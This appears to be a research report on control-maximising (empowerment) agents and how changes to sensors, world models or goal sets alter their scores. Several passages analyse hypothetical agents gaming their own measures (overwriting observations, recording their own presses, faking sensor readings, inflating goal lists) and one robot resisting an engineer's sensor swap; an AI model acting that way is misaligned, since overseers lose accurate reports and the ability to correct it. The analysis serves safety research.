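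Hibbard proposes a way to stop agents from deluding themselves. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model's states instead of from the observations. He compares this to his confidence that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, even though he can't see or hear them. Their happiness matters to him, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would stop him from knowing how they are.

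In one of his examples, a variable in the environment takes a new random value every four steps. The agent scores a point whenever it guesses the next value correctly. It normally observes the variable, but it can also overwrite its own observation with any value. If it keeps observing the variable, it guesses correctly 87.5% of the time. If it overwrites its observations, it guesses correctly only half the time, so it chooses not to overwrite them.

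An agent that maximised control over its readings would behave differently in the same world. Nothing it does affects the variable, so without overwriting it has 0 bits of control. By overwriting, it can make its observation true or false at will, which gives it 1 bit. If it instead measured its control over the variable itself, as Hibbard's proposal suggests, it would have 0 bits whatever it did, which is the right answer. (These control scores are new.)

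Hibbard's reason for an agent to watch the world applies only partly to an agent that maximises control. If a switch determines which button raises the shutter, a robot that can see the switch has 1 bit of control over the shutter, and a robot that has covered its camera has 0 because it can't predict what either button will do. But if the left button always raises the shutter, a robot has 1 bit of control even with its camera covered, so it loses no control by watching its own screen instead of the world.

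The larger difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's solution is a *specification*, a description that the agent later matches to something in the model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find John Smith and his health in whatever model it learns. He acknowledges that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. He also acknowledges that the match may change as the agent learns more, which is de Blanc's ontological crisis.

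The specification of a control objective has to identify the outcomes that count. "The position of the shutter" stops working if a new model has no shutter, or has several things that might be the shutter. "Every state in the model" always matches something, but it gives the recomputed score, which changes whenever the list of states changes. "Every state in the model" also includes the echo. A screen that displays the robot's presses is a real object in the room, so an accurate model includes it, and the robot controls it. Hibbard's proposal removes the reward for falsified readings but leaves the reward for building a machine that records what the agent did.

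### Would the agent prefer a finer model?

If a control-maximiser chose its own world model by recomputed empowerment, it would favour models with more states. By the data-processing inequality, splitting outcomes never lowers empowerment, and it raises empowerment whenever the agent's actions affect which of the new states occurs. The agent might also favour false models. A model in which the shutter had ten latches that the robot could set would score higher than the true model.

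Klyubin and colleagues got a more encouraging result in an experiment with a real robot, a Sony AIBO robot dog placed on a desk. Every two seconds, the robot tilted its head to a random angle and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. Over 1,000 actions, the experimenters repeatedly put a book in front of the robot for 100 actions and then removed it. The book affects what the robot measures at each angle, so knowing whether the book is there should increase the robot's control over its sensor.

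The researchers then searched for a two-state memory that would raise the robot's empowerment as much as possible, using only the robot's own actions and readings as input. When information about the book made a substantial difference to empowerment, the search tended to find a memory that raised empowerment nearly as much, and the memory's state closely matched whether the book was present. In effect, the robot had improved its model by looking for control, because the distinction it found corresponded to a real feature of its world.

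The distinction divides the situations the robot starts from, not the outcomes it can produce. Because telling starting situations apart never lowers an agent's average empowerment, the agent also has some protection against wilful ignorance. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the lamp with four colours is unplugged. Its control over the lamp is 1 bit. If it checks the plug, it will find that it has either 2 bits or 0, which is still 1 bit on average, so it has no reason to avoid finding out. (The lamp calculation is new.)

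With limited data, though, extra distinctions can make control appear where there is none. Suppose a light flickers at random whatever the robot does, and the robot's model distinguishes so many starting situations that the robot has tried each of its two buttons only once per situation. Half the time, the two presses happen to produce different readings, so its estimate is full control of the light there. The estimate averages 0.5 bits, although the true figure is 0. Klyubin and colleagues guarded against a related problem by making their search penalise memories whose states happened to correlate with the robot's next action.

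Their estimates also depended on how they rounded the head angles and distances into bins. With the memory ignored, the same recorded run gave estimates from 0.52 to 2.03 bits of control, depending on the number of bins. A robot that could choose its own bins could therefore nearly quadruple its score without moving.

According to Salge and colleagues, an agent can stop adding distinctions between starting situations once it has the simplest set that gives it as much empowerment as full knowledge would. Distinctions between outcomes have no similar stopping point until the agent reaches the limit set by its actions, because each new trace of what it did can add to its empowerment.

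A designer could take the choice of model away from the agent. Hibbard has his agent adopt the model that best explains its past observations, with a preference for shorter models, regardless of the effect on its utility. This prevents the agent from inventing latches. But the agent still chooses what to observe. If it expects a microscope to reveal small, controllable parts in a mechanism, it can look through the microscope, and the evidence will then require a finer model. It would have less reason to seek evidence that improved its predictions without adding outcomes.

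### Today's measure or tomorrow's

Whether the agent wants any of these changes depends on how it evaluates a future with different sensors or a different model. It could use the readings it counts today or the readings it will count then. In the same way, a teacher has a reason to enrol more pupils if the goal is as many passes as possible, but not if the goal is for every pupil on today's register to pass.

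The table compares the two for the robot in the right room, starting with the 1-bit shutter sensor. The robot that judges by today's readings counts a new reading only if it responds to the shutter as the old sensor did. All the figures are new calculations.

| Change | Score by today's readings | Score by its future readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four-button panel, same sensor | 1 bit | 1 bit |
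| Camera that shows the shutter and the latches | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| Echo of its presses in place of the sensor | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Echo, with a four-button panel | 0 bits | 8 bits |

The robot that uses its future readings has an incentive both to expand its interface and to cheat. It is indifferent between the camera and the echo, so it would choose the echo if that took even slightly fewer resources. The robot that uses today's readings gains nothing from either and would refuse the echo. The same is true of world models. An agent that counts today's states gains nothing from a longer list of states, but one that counts the states in its future model gains from almost any list that records more of its actions.

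Hibbard proves that an agent won't rewrite its utility function if it judges the rewrite by its present one. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. A control-maximiser could still tamper with its measure of control without contradicting the theorem, because its present objective can be "control over whatever readings I have at the time". Installing a new sensor changes which readings that objective refers to but doesn't rewrite the objective.

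Hibbard also points out that an agent can't judge a better predictive model by looking ahead with its current one, so it has to learn the better model from past evidence. An agent with an ordinary goal can therefore update its predictions freely without changing its utility function. If an agent's objective instead counts the states of its current model, the evidence that improves its predictions also changes that objective.

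Judging by today's readings also has drawbacks. The robot would see no value in learning to notice the latches, and it might resist an engineer who wanted to swap its worn shutter sensor for a different kind. It could still fake the readings it has. In a room where its buttons don't affect the shutter, it could fit a small flap in front of the sensor and move that instead, raising its score from 0 bits to 1.

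### Choosing the goals

POWER and attainment measure control relative to a set of goals, so the agent could tamper with those goals too. An agent that could choose the reward distribution for POWER could pick one that gives every state a reward of 1. Its POWER would then be 1 in every state, even a dead end, which is the highest possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Attainment is also easy to inflate. Each goal adds a term to the sum that is never negative, so a longer list of goals never lowers the score. The lamp device can attain three single-state goals with certainty, for a score of log2 3, or 1.58 bits. If it adds the goals "dark or dim", "dark or bright", "dim or bright" and "any of the three", it has seven certain goals and scores log2 7, or 2.81 bits, without having gained any ability. (The POWER and attainment examples are new.)

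In Heitzig and Potham's proposal, the robot is given a model of how people would behave when pursuing each possible goal. A robot that could revise this model could also raise the score by overestimating people's skill.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising attainment can game the choice of its goal family. They announce a companion manuscript about this failure and an architectural change that would fix it, but the manuscript doesn't appear to be public yet. They also warn that rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement, so they recommend that developers use one of their measures to monitor a system and not to train it. This measure estimates from interaction logs how much people's goals show in what happens.

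## Testing whether measured control survives a change of representation

The direct way to test how a control-maximising agent responds to a new world model is to replace its model partway through a run and see whether it then heads for different states. A limited search found no such experiment. De Blanc tried his translation method on small examples, but the agents in them had ordinary goals rather than the goal of maximising control.

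The nearest discussion is in *Low impact agency* (2023), which reviews proposals for agents that should change the world as little as possible. Such an agent uses its own world model to predict both the result of its action and the baseline it compares that result with. As it learns more, its idea of a small impact may drift away from ours, which the review identifies as an ontological crisis. The review also warns that the agent has an incentive to alter its model until it believes its impact is low. It would gain from a model that left out its effects, whereas a control-maximiser gains from one that lists as many as possible.

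For evidence from running systems, we have to turn to experiments that varied something other than the model.

### Skills that differ by a few degrees

*Skill discovery* trains an agent to behave in many different ways before anyone gives it a task. In the method of *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), known as DIAYN, the agent receives a random code Z, such as a number from 1 to 8, and learns a separate behaviour, or skill, for each code. A second network looks at the state S and guesses the code. The agent earns more reward the easier the code is to guess, which increases

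I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

The objective is the mutual information between skill and state, so it resembles empowerment with skills in place of action sequences. With eight equally likely skills, it reaches its maximum of 3 bits when the network can always identify the skill from the state.

*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) points out that the objective can reach its maximum even when different skills lead to only marginally different states. In its example, the joint angles of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, can show which skill the robot is using. Small differences like these are usually easier to learn than large movements. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) adds that neural networks easily detect minor numerical differences, and *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) reports that methods using this objective often learn "static"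 skills that cover few states.

This is the best available evidence that an agent trained on such an objective will settle for whichever differences between its listed states are easiest to produce. If Ant's states recorded only its position in the room, it would get no reward for bending its joints and would have to walk. But the researchers who noticed the problem mostly changed the objective and kept the same list of states.

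Their later methods reward the agent for how far its skills take it. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) compares three measures of distance. LSD (2022) uses the straight-line distance between the coordinates of two states. CSD (2023) uses −log q(s′|s), where q is a learned estimate of how likely the agent is to go from state s to s′, so unusual transitions count as long ones. METRA uses the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to the other.

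New calculations show that each of these distances can change with the world model. Suppose a robot can either turn its own arm by 90 degrees or push a box half a metre. If its model uses degrees and metres, the straight-line distances are 90 and 0.5, so it turns its arm. If the model uses radians and centimetres, they are 1.57 and 50, so it pushes the box. Changing the units only renames the states, so it wouldn't affect mutual information.

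CSD was partly a response to this preference for easy movements of the robot's own arm, but its distance is sensitive to chance. A transition with probability 1/2 has a length of 1 bit. If a new model splits the outcome into eight equally likely states that the agent can't choose between, the transition to each has probability 1/16 and a length of 4 bits, although the agent has gained no control.

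METRA's distance depends on which states exist, though not on units. If the state includes a permanent log of button presses, no number of steps can turn one log into a different log of the same length. Taken literally, the definition makes two states with different logs of the same length infinitely far apart, even if nobody ever reads the log.

A distance serves much the same purpose as the weights in Nehring and Puppe's measure of diversity, and someone has to choose it. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) instead has the agent learn skills that control particular state variables with few side effects on the rest. An earlier method, DUSDi, discouraged side effects with a penalty on mutual information, which doesn't always work. If every skill breaks the same vase, the broken vase gives no information about which skill the agent used, so there is no penalty. Focusing on chosen variables rules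 out Ant's trick if joint angles aren't among them. But the variables come from a world model too, so a new model may require a new choice.

### Measuring the control of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) measures how much influence language models have when they act over many turns, for example by browsing a website. Its measure, *effective empowerment*, is the mutual information between an action and a later state, averaged over the situations the agent meets. It uses the actions the agent tends to take instead of the p(a) that maximises this information, so it measures the control the agent exercises. An agent that always took the same action in a given situation would score zero, however many other actions were available.

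These agents receive text, which can describe one state in many ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" give the same position, but a program that counts distinct strings treats them as two states. Song and colleagues therefore use a pretrained language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, which they compress to 32. Two small networks learn to pick out the later observation that really followed from among decoys taken from other runs. The estimator does this once with the agent's action and once without it, and the difference in scores indicates how much the action reveals about the future.

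The researchers first tested the estimator on two text games, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. They then had a language model reword the observations. In the grid game, the typical error was 0.302 bits for counting strings and 0.048 bits for their estimator. In the Tower of Hanoi, it was 0.438 bits for counting strings and 0.127 bits for their estimator.

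As with the chance splits described earlier, rewording leaves true empowerment unchanged, but a method that counts strings needs far more data to estimate it accurately. The experiment therefore shows that an estimator can cope with superficial changes of description. Song and colleagues also compared text encoders and found that the choice affects accuracy. But both tests compare estimates with a fixed true value, which depends on how the researchers defined a state of the game. Neither shows whether a different division into states would change which situations score highest.

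Song and colleagues' main finding is that models with higher effective empowerment often do better at tasks. They ran four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. On three of the four sites, the correlation between empowerment and reward (which is reduced the longer a task takes) was between 0.83 and 0.94. These figures are weak evidence because each is based on only four models. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, and across all 16 combinations of model and site the correlation was 0.39.

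Two of the exceptions show how much the empowerment score depends on which outcomes are counted as distinct. On the imitation Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside websites in about 40% of its runs. It reached many different pages and had a fairly high empowerment score, although it did badly at its tasks. In a shop customer-service test, smaller models had higher empowerment scores than larger ones because they invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages.

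A coarser list of states could treat all error messages as one state called "failed". The measure would then no longer include the smaller models' control over which error message appeared, and the ranking might reverse. Someone could check this with the existing logs, but they would still learn nothing about a control-maximiser's preferences, because none of these models was trying to maximise empowerment.

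### Choosing what the sensor reports

Shah and colleagues use a matrix, C, to select what an agent seeks to control. Changing C would be an easy way to swap sensors, but their experiments don't do this. In both their flock simulation and a second simulation with two pendulums, each agent's sensor always selects that agent's own angle.

The pendulum experiment shows that behaviour depends on whose control an agent maximises. The two pendulums each have a motor, and an elastic tendon joins their tips. When each agent maximises its own empowerment and one motor is much stronger, the stronger agent tends to swing upright and hold the weaker one back. With similar motors, both can reach the upright position. If the right agent instead maximises the left agent's empowerment, the left one gets upright over a much larger range of motor strengths, including some where it couldn't do so alone.

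Shah and colleagues reasonably expect different sensors to produce different kinds of group behaviour, and a new example shows how this could happen. A robot can push a trolley along a carpet to any of four positions, where the trolley always comes to rest, or it can set a fixed flywheel spinning at any of four speeds. If C selects position, the trolley gives the robot 2 bits of control and the flywheel gives it none. If C selects speed, the scores are reversed. If C selects both, the robot has no preference. Klyubin and colleagues did vary the sensor in practice by evolving it, but they aimed to find the best sensor for each starting place, not to see where an agent would go after its sensor was swapped.

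### An agent that revises its list of objects

Some agents already revise their world models during a task. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that plays the games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that doesn't explain the rules or the goal to the player. The system receives only pixels, from which it builds a list of objects with types and properties. It then writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do. When a prediction fails, the system revises the program, and sometimes the list too.

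It also keeps a record of what happened each time it applied an action to a type of object in a particular context. Because its models assume that the games are deterministic, mixed results suggest that it has failed to distinguish two kinds of situation. For m possible effects, the system estimates the probability of each as

(1 + times observed) / (m + total observations)

and divides the entropy of these estimates by log m. A result near 1 means that the effect is very uncertain, because the system has either too little data or too few distinctions.

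Suppose, using figures made up for this report, that ten clicks on grey squares changed the colour five times and did nothing five times. The estimated probabilities are 6/12 each, so the uncertainty is 1. If the square had a white border in all five successes and none of the failures, the system can add the border as a property and split the clicks into two groups. Each group then has probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7, and the uncertainty falls to 0.59. The system looks for the split that reduces uncertainty most.

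With the language model Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4% on a measure of efficiency relative to human players, compared with 1.5% for the language model alone. Without the record of uncertain effects, it completed 12 games and scored 58.2%. In a separate test on one game, forcing the program to attach its rules to object types made its predictions less accurate. When the program committed early to the wrong types, the mistake also took a lot of work to repair.

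OPINE-World pursues the game's reward rather than control, so it can test its guesses about the goal. It restates its current guess as conditions on the objects in its list. If it meets those conditions and receives no reward, the guess was wrong. A control-maximiser that adds borders to its list of properties gets no such signal about whether control over borders should count.

The system would still be a good place to test a control objective. Its successive models are programs, so a researcher could start each one from the same screen and count the states that a few actions can reach. But some of the programs keep a history of earlier observations when the current screen isn't enough to predict what comes next. In one of the games, clicking a square advances its colour through a sequence. With three squares that change independently and at least three colours, two clicks can produce six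 different patterns, or 2.58 bits. If the state also records the order of the clicks, there are nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits. The researcher would have to decide whether that history counts. (This application is new.)

### A test that compares two models

The following procedure is new. It needs a simulated world, two world models and a way to estimate control.

1. Save about 50 situations as snapshots of the simulator, so that both models can score exactly the same ones. Fix the agent's interface, the control formula and the horizon in seconds.
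2. Train five copies of each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values. If control has to be estimated, retrain the estimator as well.
3. Score all the situations with each copy. For the new model, calculate both the recomputed score and the fixed-partition score. Add the carried score if the agent might use it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between copies of the same model, then between copies of different models. The first figure shows how much the rankings vary through estimation error alone.
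5. Let the agent choose an action in every situation using each copy, and count how often the choices differ, again within and between models.
6. Repeat the test with two artificial changes. Attach a coin toss to every state, which shouldn't alter empowerment, then add a latch that the agent can control in only some situations, which should. If the test reports a change in the first case or misses one in the second, the estimates aren't good enough.

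The best models to begin with are those in which every new state lies inside one old state. In other models, an uncertain translation map can change the fixed-partition scores, as it did in the corridor.

Retraining the estimator matters because differences between scores can be small. Song and colleagues trained theirs three times for each combination of model and website, and published results for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3. On every site, GPT-4o's lowest score was above the other two models' highest, so its lead is unlikely to come from variation between training runs. The scores of GPT-4o-mini and o3 overlapped on three of the four sites. On one of these, their averages were 0.356 and 0.362 bits, while o3's scores ranged from 0.328 to 0.421. If swapping world models reversed the order of two situations by 0.006 bits, it would be a mistake to treat the reversal as meaningful.

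Retraining doesn't reveal errors that every copy shares. When Song and colleagues scored failed attempts to log in to a website, the average score was −0.094 bits, although the true value can't be negative. The artificial changes in step 6 help expose such errors because the right answer is known in advance.

The test has to compare actions as well as rankings. Suppose an agent ranks five rooms and goes to the top one. If the new model only swaps the top two, the rank correlation is 0.9, but the agent goes to a different room. If the new model instead keeps the top room and reverses the order of the other four, the correlation is 0, yet the agent goes to the same room. For a similar reason, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reported both kinds of agreement in their simulations comparing empowerment with attainment.

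| Result | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same model agree closely, and so do the two models | The change of model doesn't affect these rankings | Whether a third model would agree |
| The recomputed ranking changes, but the fixed-partition ranking doesn't | The new list of states caused the change | Whether the agent should count the new states |
| Both rankings change in the same way | The new model's predictions are enough to explain the change | Whether those predictions are correct |
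| The rankings change, but the chosen actions don't | The change makes no difference to these choices | Whether it would matter elsewhere or over a longer horizon |
| Copies of the same model disagree as much as the two models do | The estimates are too noisy to detect an effect | Whether there is one |

A researcher can settle the question about predictions by restoring a snapshot, carrying out the actions and counting how often each outcome occurs. If the models differ only in which outcomes they distinguish, both can predict the results perfectly, and further trials will not provide evidence for one over the other.
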